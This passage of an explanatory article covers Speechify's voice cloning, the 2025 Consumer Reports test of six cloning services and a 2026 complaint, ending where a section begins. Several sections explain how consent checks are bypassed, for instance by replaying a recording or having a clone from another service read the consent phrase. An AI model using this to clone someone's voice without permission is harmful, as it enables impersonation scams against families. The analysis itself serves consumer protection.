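# Speechify's voice cloning and the 2025 Consumer Reports finding of weak consent safeguards

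## Speechify, voice cloning and the problem of consent

Speechify is an American company that makes text-to-speech software, which reads written text aloud in a synthetic voice. It also sells voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to make a synthetic copy of their voice that can speak any text. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products and services, published a study of six voice cloning services. Four of them, including Speechify, had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. Without such a check, a stranger can clone a voice from a social media video and use it in an imposter scam, in which the scammer pretends to be someone the victim trusts.

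### The company and its products

Cliff Weitzman, who founded and runs Speechify, is dyslexic. According to his biography on the podcast Dyslexia Journey, he could not read in his first years at school and learned English at 13 from Harry Potter audiobooks. Brown University, where he earned his degree, says he first built Speechify to get through his course readings as a student. The reading app launched in 2017. Stripe, which processes Speechify's payments, says in a marketing case study that Speechify has more than 60 million users, but this figure does not separate out paying or active users.

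In February 2023 the entertainment group Endeavor had Speechify generate the audio of its chief executive's opening remarks on a results call. Speechify then launched a cloning product on August 1, 2023, according to Product Hunt's *Speechify AI Voice Cloning* (2023), a listing on a site where companies announce new software. Customers spoke into a laptop for 30 seconds and received a voice that could speak for as long as they liked. The reading app seems to have gained cloning with version 3.0, which Product Hunt's *Speechify* dates to February 28, 2024. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from The Process Hacker's *Speechify 3.0 iOS App*, a post on a blog that earns commission from its links, in which the blogger looked forward to hearing the news in a grandmother's voice.

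By 2026 Speechify had three main products, and each offered cloning in some form.

| Product | What it does | Monthly price in 2026 | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading app | Reads documents, web pages and scanned text aloud | Free, or $29 for Premium | Yes, for listening in one's own voice |
| Speechify Studio | Makes voiceovers and dubs recordings into other languages | Free, $19 (Starter) or $49 (Creator) | Starter and above |
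| Speechify API | Lets other companies' software use Speechify's voices and cloning | Free, $10 (Starter), $99 (Pro) or $499 (Scale) | Starter and above |

The API prices come from Speechify. Those for the reading app and Studio come from the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for the group and addressed to US regulators. Studio charges 600 credits for ten minutes of speech, so the 7,200 credits in the $19 plan buy two hours. According to the complaint, Speechify advertises monthly fees but charges for a full year at once, which would make the real entry price $228.

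Speechify charges API users nothing to create a voice clone and no more to use it than a stock voice, according to its *Voice cloning pricing*. The newest speech model has a list price of $20 per million characters on the Starter plan, so a 1,000-character script, roughly a minute of speech, costs about two cents. Creating a clone was also free when Consumer Reports ran its test, NBC Miami reported in March 2025.

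### How a short recording becomes a voice

Ordinary text-to-speech uses a voice from a catalog, while voice cloning copies one from a sample of somebody speaking. Speechify's *What is voice cloning* describes two methods: zero-shot cloning, which needs 10 to 30 seconds of clean speech, and fine-tuned cloning, which needs hours of it.

Cloning a voice from a short sample works because most of the learning happens before the customer supplies one. Engineers usually train a neural network on recordings of many people, with transcripts. The network learns how written words map to sounds, which speakers of a language largely share, and how speakers differ in pitch, timbre, pace and accent. A component called a speaker encoder then reduces a new sample to a list of numbers describing the voice, discarding most of the information about what the person said. Some newer systems skip this step and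 place the sample itself before the text, as speech for the model to continue. When the customer types a sentence, the model predicts, moment by moment, how it would sound in a voice with those characteristics, and a last stage turns the prediction into an audio file.

So the sample need not contain any of the words the clone will later speak. It only has to show where the speaker's voice falls within the range of human voices the model already covers. "Zero-shot" means the model gets no further training on the new speaker.

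Speechify's *Voice cloning · API* explains the process for programmers. They send Speechify a voice sample, in the language they want to generate, along with proof of the speaker's consent, and get back an identifier for the new voice. Their software can then send that identifier with any text and receive speech. The newest model works in 48 languages, and a clone speaks foreign ones with the accent of the original recording. Studio customers do the same through a web page. According to the Consumer Federation of America, the clip they provide there can be as short as five seconds.

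In fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model on hours of one person's speech so that its output resembles that person more closely than zero-shot cloning does. A long recording can capture habits that half a minute will probably miss, such as how the person asks a question or reads a list. Speechify calls zero-shot results "good" and fine-tuned results "best", but these are a seller's ratings, not measurements. Its staff arrange fine-tuned voices for well-known narrators and brands.

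The consent problem arises mainly with the short method, which needs only thirty seconds of speech. Many people have posted that much online, and a customer can turn it into a voice without anyone's help. Fine-tuning requires hours of clean audio, which few private people have left where a stranger can find it, and the customer has to deal with Speechify's employees.

### Uses and misuses

Voice cloning can help people who have lost their voice to illness or soon will. Speechify suggests recording a voice before its owner loses it, so that a communication device can later speak in that voice instead of a generic one. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* also lists people who can no longer speak among those who benefit. Other uses are commercial. A clone of an author's voice can narrate a whole book from the manuscript and read the translated editions. Film dubbing can keep an actor's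 voice across languages, and a podcast editor can fix a botched line without asking the host to re-record it.

In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee as Consumer Reports' director of technology policy, Brookman (2025) accepts that voice cloning has many legitimate uses but is concerned about phone scams. In what Americans call the grandparent scam, a caller claims that a relative has wrecked a car or landed in jail and needs money fast. Scammers once had to rely on a rough imitation of the young relative, but they can now try using a copy of the real voice made from a social media clip.

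In February 2024 Consumer Reports asked people across the United States whether they had received calls of this kind. A member in New York got a call from a "grandson" who said he had been in an accident at college and needed $5,000. The member went to the bank and did not believe the teller who warned that it was a scam. A person in Massachusetts with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work also fell for a call, from a "nephew" who knew family details. Two others recognized the scam, but not from the voice. Another New Yorker thought the voice sounded exactly right but noticed that the caller said "Gramma", while the real grandson says "Gramma Beth". A parent in Minnesota heard what sounded like a daughter sobbing, then checked a location app, which showed her at home.

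Such accounts are recollections and cannot establish that software produced the voice. A frightened grandparent may mistake any distressed young man for a grandson, and NBC Miami points out that grandparent scams are older than the technology. Other cases offer firmer evidence. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs, a Speechify competitor, to clone Joe Biden's voice, and voters received a robocall urging them to stay home. The consultant admitted his part and received a $6 million fine. In a case the press reported in 2019, the managing director of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary, believing he was talking to his boss.

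The amount of money people lose to voice-cloning scams each year is unknown. People debating the issue usually cite the total for all imposter scams, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, compiles from fraud reports. Reported losses were nearly $2.7 billion in 2023, $2.95 billion in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. The FTC (2026) also counted more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025 and ranked them as the most common kind of scam for the ninth year in a row.

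These totals cover all kinds of impersonation, whether by phone, text message, email, social media or search result. In 2025 people reported losing nearly $1 billion to scammers posing as businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million to those posing as government agencies. Together these losses make up more than half of the total. In most of these frauds the victim has no familiar voice to recognize, so a clone would add little. Reports of government impersonation rose 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice.

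The upward trend in imposter-scam losses doesn't point to cloning in particular either. Reported losses to all fraud grew faster, from just over $10 billion in 2023 to about $16 billion in 2025, so the share due to imposter scams fell from roughly 27% to 22%. Cloned-voice calls may still have multiplied within that share, but the FTC's totals don't show whether they did, and NBC Miami found little research on how often audio scams use AI. The Consumer Federation of America's comparison of the $3.5 billion in imposter-scam losses with the price of a Speechify subscription shows how cheap the tool is relative to what impersonation in general can earn, but not how much cloning contributes.

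### Why consent is hard to check

A voice cloning service cannot tell from the sound of a recording who uploaded it or whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. A clip that a stranger saved from TikTok can be as good a sample as one that a novelist recorded to clone their own voice.

Checking the customer's identity would help investigators afterwards, but it would not show whether the speaker had consented, because customers often have good reason to clone someone else's voice. A publisher may want to clone a narrator's voice, or a game studio an actor's. Speechify's *AI Voice Generator*, the App Store listing for its iPhone voiceover app, offers to "Clone your voice or others (with permission)". That permission has to come from the speaker, but the company deals with the customer.

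The simplest safeguard is self-attestation. The user declares, usually by ticking a box, that they have the right to clone a voice, and nobody checks. Speechify and three other services asked for nothing more in the 2025 study. The declaration reminds honest customers of the rule and gives the company grounds to close an account, but it does nothing to stop someone who already intends to commit fraud, since that person will also be willing to make a false declaration.

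Collecting a speaker's details does not by itself prove that they consented. Speechify's *What is voice cloning* describes a mandatory record of the speaker's full name and email address, and concludes that "a voice is only ever cloned with permission". That does not follow, because whoever uploads the sample can also type in a name and an address. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* makes the same distinction, calling a name and an email "asserted" consent and saying that the company is replacing this on its API with something stronger.

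The stronger kind is verified consent, a technical check that the person whose voice is to be cloned has recorded their agreement. It usually begins with a consent phrase, which the service sets and the speaker must read aloud before cloning. If the phrase is new each time, no old interview or video will contain it. Software transcribes the recording and checks the transcript against the phrase.

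A scammer could get around the phrase by reading it in their own voice and then uploading a sample of the victim's. To prevent this, a service also needs speaker matching, in which software compares the two recordings to judge whether the same person is speaking. Matching without the phrase would be equally weak, since two clips from one YouTube channel would pass.

Even then the check can fail. A scammer might clone the victim's voice on a laxer service and have that clone read the phrase, a method NBC Miami mentions in connection with Descript, another company in the 2025 study. Speaker matching also depends on a chosen threshold for similarity. One that is too strict rejects honest customers who have a cold or a different microphone, and one that is too loose may accept a sibling or a good mimic. The check also excludes people who have already lost their speech, who perhaps have the best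 claim to a clone. They have only old recordings and cannot read a phrase aloud, so a service that requires verified consent needs another way to accept them.

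## What Consumer Reports tested and how the companies answered

Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, published the study on March 10, 2025. According to Consumer Reports' summary from the same day, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning: Speechify, ElevenLabs, PlayHT and Lovo. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had some kind of technical check.

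### How the study worked

Brookman told the Senate that the researchers picked companies that offered free or cheap cloning and had different safeguards against misuse. They tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice on each service using publicly available audio, as a stranger could. For each service, they noted which personal details they had to give, what the clone cost and whether any technology checked for the speaker's consent.

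The researchers also read the companies' privacy policies and sent each company written questions in November 2024. According to Gradient Flow, the questions covered how the companies used and secured customers' data and how they prevented unauthorized clones. The cloning attempts are the strongest part of the study because the researchers saw the results directly. They had to rely on what the companies wrote to learn what happens to a recording after a customer uploads it.

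### What the six services required

| Service | Consent check | Details needed for an account | Price of a clone | Result with existing audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Name, email or both | Free | Clone made easily |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Name, email or both | Free | Clone made easily |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Name, email or both | Free | Clone made easily |
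| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | Payment details as well | $5 | Clone made easily |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | Payment details as well | $1 | Clone made by playing the audio aloud, but a poor likeness |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name, email or both | Free | Existing audio not enough by itself |

At the first four services, a ticked box or some comparable declaration was enough, and no technology limited customers to cloning their own voices.

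Speechify also offered cloning for free and asked for little more than a name or an email address at sign-up. Anyone can open an email account under an invented name, so a victim or the police would have had little information for tracing whoever misused a clone. Consumer Reports noted that Speechify's marketing suggested using its tools for prank calls. A prank call in a stock voice need not harm anyone, but one that relies on a familiar voice works best if the person being imitated hasn't been warned, which fits badly with a rule requiring that person's consent.

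In May 2024 Michigan Public (2024) carried a report on an earlier test of voice cloning tools by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse and disinformation. Speechify's policies already prohibited cloning people without their consent, but the company did not seem to have any means of enforcing this. PlayHT had no such policy. Gedye's finding about Speechify therefore repeated an earlier one, which the company had had just over nine months to act on. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America found that Speechify still used a tick box and an email-only sign-up.

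Descript had the strongest check of the six. Customers had to record a specific consent statement, but someone could get around this by having a clone from another service read it. NBC Miami described the statement as difficult to falsify except in this way, while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that Consumer Reports thought the bypass would be easy. Both descriptions can be true. Forging the statement takes a second cloning service, but in early 2025 four of the six services in this small sample would have supplied the clone, three of them free of charge, so Descript's protection depended partly on its competitors' safeguards.

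Resemble AI required customers to record audio in real time instead of uploading a file. The researchers got around this by playing an existing recording from a computer. A microphone picks up both live speech and playback, so a service needs software that looks for signs of playback to tell them apart. Brookman told the Senate that both Descript and Resemble AI made customers speak a specific phrase, but NBC Miami and IT Brew mention only live recording at Resemble AI. If Resemble AI did require a set phrase, its software cannot have checked for it very strictly, because an old recording of the employee would not have contained it.

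Consumer Reports said its Resemble AI clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. A likely reason is that sound loses detail and picks up echo when a microphone records it from a loudspeaker, and the model copies these defects along with the voice. The check may therefore have provided some protection even though it failed to prevent the cloning. How much is uncertain, because phone calls also degrade sound, and scammers fooled grandparents with rough imitations long before cloning software existed.

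Resemble AI is also why news reports disagree on the number of weak services. Consumer Reports counted four because it asked whether a company had put any technical obstacle in the customer's way. NBC's reporters counted five because they asked whether the obstacle could be bypassed easily, and Resemble AI's could. The difference matters to a company deciding what to build, because a check that stops only careless users is an achievement by the first standard but hardly differs from a tick box by the second. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* quotes the study's position that "imperfect safeguards are better than none".

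Charging customers does more to identify them than to deter scammers. A $5 fee will not deter a scammer seeking $5,000 in bail money, and Biometric Update dismisses ElevenLabs' fee as not much of a barrier. But the four services that asked for only a name or an email address were also the only free ones. ElevenLabs and Resemble AI required payment, which usually leaves a record that investigators can follow. Stolen and prepaid cards weaken this protection but do not remove it.

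### What happened to customers' recordings

The privacy policies differed widely. According to Gradient Flow, some companies reserved the right to train their models on customers' voice data or to share it with third parties. The researchers also looked at whether customers could have their data deleted.

Customers who clone their own voice risk a leak, and they cannot replace a voice as they would a password. Some banks identify callers by voice, and Gradient Flow lists bypassing such systems among the main risks of cloning. People whose voices are cloned without permission are worse off, because their recordings may end up in a company's training data even though they never saw the privacy policy and don't know there is anything to delete.

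Some companies told the researchers that they protected data more than their policies required. This benefits customers if it is true, but outsiders cannot verify it, and it gives customers less security than a written policy would. A company whose policy promises not to train on recordings has to change the policy before it starts, which customers can notice, while a company that refrains without promising to can start at any time under its existing policy.

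### The companies' answers

Not every company replied to the questions. ElevenLabs gave the fullest answer reported in the press. Biometric Update reports that the company said it already had customer screening, a voice CAPTCHA and a technology called No-Go Voice, which blocks clones of hundreds of public figures. A voice CAPTCHA has users read something aloud to show that they are people, not machines. ElevenLabs also said it was adopting the standards of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that promotes labels recording where a file came from. Under these standards, the company attaches cryptographically signed data to the audio it generates.

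These measures address different problems from the one in Gedye's test. The researchers used ElevenLabs to clone a colleague's voice after making a simple declaration, so the voice CAPTCHA evidently did not apply to the kind of clone they made. No-Go Voice is a sensible response to cases such as the fake Biden robocall, but it cannot help a college student whose grandparents are the target, because the student's voice is not on the list. The signed data can show a journalist or a social media platform that a file is synthetic, if nobody has removed it. A phone call transmits only the sound, so the signed data never reaches the person who answers.

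In a statement to NBC News, a Resemble AI spokesperson acknowledged the potential for misuse and said the company had "implemented robust safeguards to prevent the creation of deepfakes". The word "robust" seems inconsistent with the test, in which playing a recording aloud was enough to create a clone. The company's best defense would have been that the resulting clone was poor, but the part of the statement that NBC published does not mention this.

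NBC Miami, IT Brew, Biometric Update and Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) all covered the study, but none carried a comment from Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo or Descript. Companies ignore critical reports for many reasons, so Speechify's silence is not an admission. Still, the company did not publicly explain why it relied on a tick box or promise to replace it.

### What Consumer Reports asked companies to do

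Visar Berisha of Arizona State University and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, told IT Brew that individuals can do very little to protect themselves against malicious cloning. Steve Grobman, McAfee's chief technology officer, told Axios that families should agree on a code word that a caller must give, but he acknowledged that people cannot remove their voices from the internet. The study's recommendations therefore assign most of the work to the companies. Consumer Reports drew them up with computer scientists and specialists in digital media forensics.

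Consumer Reports mainly recommends that companies confirm the speaker's consent, for example by having users upload audio of a unique script. It says companies should also collect credit card details along with names and email addresses, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer. It also recommends that they detect and block unauthorized clones of influential people, such as politicians and celebrities, much as ElevenLabs says it does.

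Consumer Reports also wants "semantic guardrails", software that automatically flags and blocks phrases common in scams, sexual content and other harmful material in the text a clone is given to speak. Such a filter would catch a script in which a grandchild begs for bail money. It would also catch the same scene in a novel, and a scammer can reword a script until it passes. Still, it is the only one of these measures that could stop a customer who already has a clone from using it to defraud someone.

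To make generated audio recognizable, companies should add a watermark, a pattern in the sound that software can find but listeners do not notice, and update the technique as research advances. They should also provide a tool for checking whether a recording came from their own product. This is easier than detecting synthetic speech in general, and software often fails at the general task, according to NBC Miami. ElevenLabs has also helped with general detection. Biometric Update reports that Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, had received more than 295 hours of synthetic speech through a partnership with ElevenLabs, about a fifth of its training data. Detection helps most when someone has a recording and time to examine it, so it is less useful to a grandparent on the phone, who usually has neither.

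The most drastic suggestion is that companies consider giving up self-service cloning. Their staff would supervise each clone, only those who need the voice model would have access to it, and a contract would specify who is liable for misuse. Speechify already does roughly this when it arranges fine-tuned voices for narrators and brands. Doing it for everyone would be expensive, and customers who want to hear documents in their own voice would have to wait for an employee. When the study came out, Microsoft and OpenAI were being even more cautious, holding back their cloning tools from wider release for fear of misuse, according to Biometric Update.

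The study recommends that companies collect as little customer data as possible, let customers opt out of having recordings kept, and not reuse voice data or voice models. It also recommends that they train only on recordings whose speakers agreed to that use, and that they follow reasonable security practices, including a program through which outsiders can report flaws.

Gedye told eWeek that simple steps would make unauthorized cloning harder, "but some companies aren't taking them". The description fits the consent check, which Descript already used while offering clones for free. It fits watermarking and script filters less well, because they need continuing research and can fail without anyone noticing. Consumer Reports also argued that products with minimal safeguards may break existing consumer protection law.

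### How far the findings reach

Consumer Reports chose the six products to cover a range of practices, not at random, and six are too few to represent the whole market. Its finding that four of them lacked a consent check therefore does not mean that two-thirds of all cloning services lack one. The finding about each named company does not depend on the sample size.

Using only one person's voice is a limited weakness, because a tick box works the same way whoever is speaking. Other voices would very probably have passed at the same four services. More voices would have helped in judging the quality of the clones, since software may copy some accents and ages better than others. They would also be necessary for testing speaker matching, which can fail for some people and not for others.

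Consumer Reports mainly found that clones were easy to make. It did not measure how many listeners they would deceive. Michigan Public reported that the CCDH researchers judged every clip they heard from Speechify and PlayHT plausible, though people who know a clip is fake may not be the best judges of it. Rahul Sood, chief product officer at the security company Pindrop, told Axios that people can no longer tell cloned voices from real ones by ear, but Pindrop sells fraud detection and benefits when people believe this.

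The study also doesn't show how often people misuse clones. IT Brew cites a 2023 survey by McAfee, which sells security software, in which 25% of 7,000 people said they had experienced an AI voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. This number is much less alarming than it looks, because dozens of people who know the same victim can all answer yes, and few victims can know whether the voice they heard came from software.

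A more basic objection is that commercial safeguards may be pointless while free alternatives exist. Anyone can download open-source cloning software, and Gradient Flow says some of these tools produce convincing copies from a short sample. Scammers can run this software on their own computers without providing an email address or consent statement, so a determined criminal could switch to it if Speechify introduced a strict check.

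This does not contradict Gedye, whom Biometric Update quotes as saying only that companies can make it "a bit harder" to clone someone without consent. Brookman adds that in the vast majority of the cases described in the testimony, scammers used commercial products, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building AI tools themselves. Installing and running a model takes more effort than opening a website, so some people who would misuse the website will not bother.

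The cases that come to light may overstate this, because a clone from a company with customer records is easier to trace than one made at home. The difference in effort may also shrink, since Gradient Flow expected cloning models to run on phones before long. A scammer with such an app would have little reason to use Speechify. Until then, consent checks at commercial services should deter opportunists, such as a student who wants to humiliate a teacher, more reliably than they deter organized criminals.

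## Speechify in 2026: a second test and a new consent check

On July 27, 2026, more than sixteen months after Consumer Reports published its study, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced a complaint about Speechify based on a new test of its products. UCLA law students prepared the complaint, and its findings are allegations from a party that wants regulators to act. Speechify does not appear to have responded publicly, and the Consumer Federation of America says the company did not answer Consumer Reports' questions for the 2025 study either. By the end of September, however, Speechify had replaced the consent check on its API with a much stricter one.

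### What the students tested

The students opened accounts on the free and paid tiers of the reading app and on Speechify Studio. They tried cloning the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed his, to see whether Speechify protected either. In Studio they cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall.

The students also gave Speechify the text of several well-known scams. Some, such as a demand for a small delivery fee or a warning from a supposed tax official, work in any voice, so they mainly tested whether Speechify screens what customers type. Others, such as a boss asking for gift cards or a grandchild asking for bail money, are more convincing in a voice the victim knows. The students report that Speechify read all of these messages aloud in both stock and cloned voices.

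The complaint gives no count of the clones or messages. This hardly matters for judging the consent check, since a single clone made without permission shows that a stranger can get past it. But the students report no trial with listeners, so their test, like the one in 2025, doesn't show how many people the clones would fool.

### What Speechify's software accepted

Studio showed customers a script to read aloud. The students played a recording with different words, and Studio accepted it. They could also skip the script by uploading an audio file. After that, Studio required only a name and a ticked box, the same self-attestation that Consumer Reports had found. It accepted any name, even a different one for each voice.

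The Consumer Federation of America calls the script a false safeguard because customers would assume that Speechify checks the reading. Speechify may never have meant the script as a consent check. Its API guide includes a passage about listening to stories for anyone who needs something to read while recording a sample, and Studio's script may have had the same purpose. That would weaken the charge of deception, although the script appeared just before the consent declaration and customers could easily have thought both were part of the same procedure. Whatever the script's purpose, Studio had no technical check of consent.

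The declaration also required customers to confirm that they were not submitting the voice of a celebrity or political figure, but the Biden clone still went through. A block on cloning public figures, like the one at ElevenLabs, might have stopped the students despite their false declaration.

The students say Studio read the scam messages in a "breathless, panicked voice" without flagging them. They conclude that Speechify does not moderate text at all, which goes further than their evidence. Speechify missed some of the most familiar scams, but it could still have had a filter for other material, such as threats. The students also cite Speechify's terms, under which the company does not systematically review what users submit and acts on reports from other users. Those terms make a thorough filter unlikely but don't rule out a limited one.

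The students also found that although Studio reserves cloned voices for subscribers, a voice cloned there worked in the free version of the reading app. They present this as a way around the subscription. Since Studio's free plan does not include cloning, a customer would seemingly still have to pay once to make the clone, but could then keep using it for free. The free app does not let users download audio, but they can record it as it plays, and a scammer on the phone might not need a file.

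### Famous voices and advertisements

Some of the celebrity voices in Speechify's products come from deals with the celebrities themselves. In February 2026, 9to5Mac reported that users could choose Snoop Dogg, MrBeast or Gwyneth Paltrow as the voice of Speechify's AI assistant, and the company's chief financial officer, Pankaj Agarwal, spoke of "partnerships" with them.

In October 2022, Speechify's blog carried a post under Cliff Weitzman's name advertising a "Barack Obama voice simulator". According to the complaint, the post suggested using it for pranks and entertainment, acknowledged that people make deepfakes of public figures, and left responsible use to the customer. Speechify called the voice "Mr. President" in the product. The Consumer Federation of America found no evidence that Obama had agreed to this or licensed his voice.

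A May 2024 copy of Speechify's Chrome Web Store listing supports part of this account. It promotes "Mr. President" as a very recognizable voice and, in the same sentence, an "officially licensed" Gwyneth Paltrow voice. A company with a license from a former president would have good reason to mention it there too, so the omission suggests that Speechify had none. But licenses can be private, and the listing does not name Obama.

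A consent check on customers' uploads would not affect a voice like this, because Speechify supplies it ready-made. The only safeguard is the company's decision about which voices to offer.

The complaint quotes a Speechify web page that says customers can "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and invites them to sample the voice of a loved one. The quoted lines do not tell customers to ask that person's permission. A blog post from November 2025 promoted celebrity voices for pranks, eight months after Consumer Reports criticized Speechify for marketing its tools for prank calls. The same post briefly acknowledged that such audio can be a deepfake and may be illegal in some places. The students last viewed these pages on April 6, 2026.

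Speechify's instructions to programmers were equally broad until the summer. On July 9, 2026, its API guide, *Voice Cloning*, began with the words "Clone any voice". The current version tells programmers to clone their own voice or one they have the speaker's permission to clone.

### From a typed name to a spoken phrase

The API's old consent check required only the speaker's typed name and email address. Speechify's *voice cloning ethics* described this as consent "enforced by design" because the software would not create a voice if the fields were missing, but the check ensured only that the form was filled in.

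Verified consent takes more steps. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* and its other guides describe them as follows:

1. The customer's software sends Speechify the speaker's full name and receives a consent phrase with an identifier. The phrase works once, only for that customer, and expires after a short time.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the customer records it. According to Speechify's *Voice Cloning Quickstart*, the recording must last 5 to 30 seconds.
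3. The customer sends Speechify this recording, the identifier and a separate voice sample of 10 to 30 seconds.
4. Speechify transcribes the recording and compares the transcript with the phrase.
5. Speechify compares the voice in the recording with the voice in the sample.
6. If both comparisons succeed, Speechify creates the clone and keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

Speechify no longer asks for an email address. It still asks for a name, but its guides don't mention checking it against an identity document. The evidence of consent is therefore a recording of a voice saying certain words, which an investigator could later play to the supposed speaker.

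Suppose a publisher has a clean sample of a narrator's voice and wants to clone it. If the narrator agrees and reads the phrase correctly, the words match the phrase, the voice matches the sample, and the publisher gets the clone.

Now suppose the narrator is unavailable and an assistant at the publisher reads the phrase instead. The words are correct, but the voice isn't the narrator's, so Speechify refuses and reports a speaker mismatch. Speechify does not accept consent passed on by someone else, even if the narrator gave the assistant permission by phone.

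If the narrator does the reading but changes a word by mistake, Speechify also rejects the attempt. It reports a phrase mismatch, so the publisher knows that another reading could solve the problem. The narrator has to read a new phrase, because each failed attempt uses one up. Speechify has a separate error message for recordings that are silent, too short or unreadable.

The assistant's attempt would have succeeded in the first days of the new system, when the software checked only the words in a recording. Speechify announced in *API*, a notice to programmers from August 16, 2026, that the software had begun refusing recordings in the wrong voice.

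### When the change took effect

On August 11, 2026, two weeks after the complaint, Speechify's instructions still described the typed name and email. According to Speechify's API changelog, the company announced on August 13 that it would end that method. The API version dated September 13 required the recording, and new customers had to use it from that day. Existing customers could keep using the old method until September 23, when Speechify switched it off for every version.

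A few customers may have had slightly longer. Oliff (2026) says in *Dynamic video narration using the Speechify Voice Cloning API*, a post on Speechify's site, that the software has refused the old method "on every plan" since October 6. Speechify had offered extensions to customers who needed more time, which might explain the gap.

Speechify normally gives programmers 12 months' notice before it removes a feature, but this time it gave about six weeks. It explained that cloning a voice without checking the speaker's agreement was "a safety liability". In early August, it had been presenting that method as proof of authorization.

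The announcement came 17 days after the complaint, but Speechify has not linked the two. The complaint may have led the company to act sooner. It is also quite possible that its engineers were already working on the check, since 17 days is not long to plan and build one.

Recorded consent was becoming common anyway. OpenAI asks developers for a consent recording and a short sample when they want a custom voice based on a real person. Microsoft requires a recorded statement with set wording, which customers can upload as a file. A scammer can prepare a forgery of set wording in advance or reuse one that worked, whereas Speechify's single-use phrase requires a new forgery for every attempt.

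Around the same time, Speechify opened a watermark detector to the public, which checks whether a clip contains the hidden signal the company adds to its generated audio. Consumer Reports had recommended such a tool. Speechify also gave businesses that build on its API the option to label each request with a code for the end user, so that Speechify can block one abusive person without cutting off the whole business.

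### A gate with one recording

Speechify needs speaker matching because it takes two recordings, one to prove consent and one to copy. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, a host for openly available AI models, describes a simpler arrangement that the company calls a "voice consent gate". Hugging Face published a working demonstration and the code in October 2025.

In the demonstration, a language model writes two new sentences for each speaker. One states that the speaker agrees to the use of their voice and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday subject, such as the weather or coffee, and contains a good variety of vowels and consonants. Speech recognition software checks that the speaker has read the sentences, and the system then makes the clone from the same recording.

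The recording of the sentences is the only sample, so nobody can read them in their own voice and then submit a victim's sample. The assistant at the publisher would get a clone of their own voice. Stating the consent outright also makes it harder to trick people into reading the text, since they would hear themselves agreeing to be cloned.

The arrangement reduces quality and convenience. The model has only a couple of read sentences to learn from, whereas Speechify's customers can choose the best half-minute of a narrator's work. Hugging Face suggests that programmers could adapt the gate to clone from other recordings, but they would then need to check that the speakers match. Programmers can also remove the gate from their own copy of the code, so it only restrains people who use a service that keeps it.

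### Synthetic voices

Hugging Face acknowledges that somebody could have another text-to-speech system read the consent sentence. Speechify's check can be bypassed the same way as Descript's, with a clone made on another service. The phrase's quick expiry offers little protection because generating a sentence takes seconds.

Speaker matching is poorly suited to catching this. Such software usually compares two lists of numbers like those a speaker encoder produces. A common measure treats them as vectors *a* and *b* and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

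similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The service accepts the speaker if the result exceeds its threshold. But a good clone is meant to sound like the same person, and developers of cloning models often use this score to show how good their clones are. Raising the threshold would reject honest speakers before it reliably stopped a good clone.

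Error rates from tests on human speakers are therefore a poor guide to how well matching resists synthetic voices. A service has to check separately for traces of artificial speech, which researchers call spoofing detection. Speechify's guides don't describe this step in the consent check. Speechify could at least run its own watermark detector on consent recordings, which might expose clones made with its products, though not those made with other companies' products.

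Hugging Face recommends recording consent through a microphone rather than accepting uploads. Speechify does this in its Console, a web page for using the API without writing code, where the speaker has to read the phrase into a microphone even if the customer uploaded the voice sample. A programmer who uses the API directly sends the consent recording as a file, and Speechify has to take the programmer's word for how it was made. A microphone can also pick up a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker, much as Resemble AI's check accepted an old recording in 2025.

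A scammer who can make a clone read the phrase already has a clone to use on the phone, so deceiving Speechify is worthwhile only if its copy sounds better or the scammer wants to produce speech in bulk through the API. If it works as Speechify says, the new check is a real obstacle to the more casual misuse that Oliff describes as "I scraped a podcast". The published descriptions of the check come from Speechify, and no outside group appears to have tested it.

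### Existing clones and Speechify's other products

The new check applies only when a customer creates a voice. Clones that customers made on the API with a typed name and email still work, and Speechify's guides do not require those customers to record the speaker now. A clone made without the speaker's permission in August 2026 will therefore keep working unless somebody finds it and has it removed.

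The new check also excludes people who have already lost their speech, although the old one did not. Speechify's guide for programmers says that every way of creating a new clone requires the consent recording.

Speechify also refuses to create clones for customers in some jurisdictions, though existing clones work everywhere. It identifies the jurisdiction by internet address, so if a business sends the request from its own server, Speechify uses the server's location rather than the speaker's.

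It is unknown whether Studio and the reading app use the new check. The API documentation describes the reading app as a separate product. The Console uses the check, but it is not the same as Studio. The students' findings about the script, the tick box and the Biden clone concern Studio. If Studio still works as they found it, a customer who fails the API's check can upload the same sample to Studio, tick the box and get the clone.

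## Calls for enforcement and new law

None of the laws that the Consumer Federation of America cites against Speechify expressly requires a voice cloning service to check consent. The group relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce, so the students addressed their complaint to the attorneys general as well as the FTC. They are asking for investigations, which regulators can decline to open.

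### The unfairness claim

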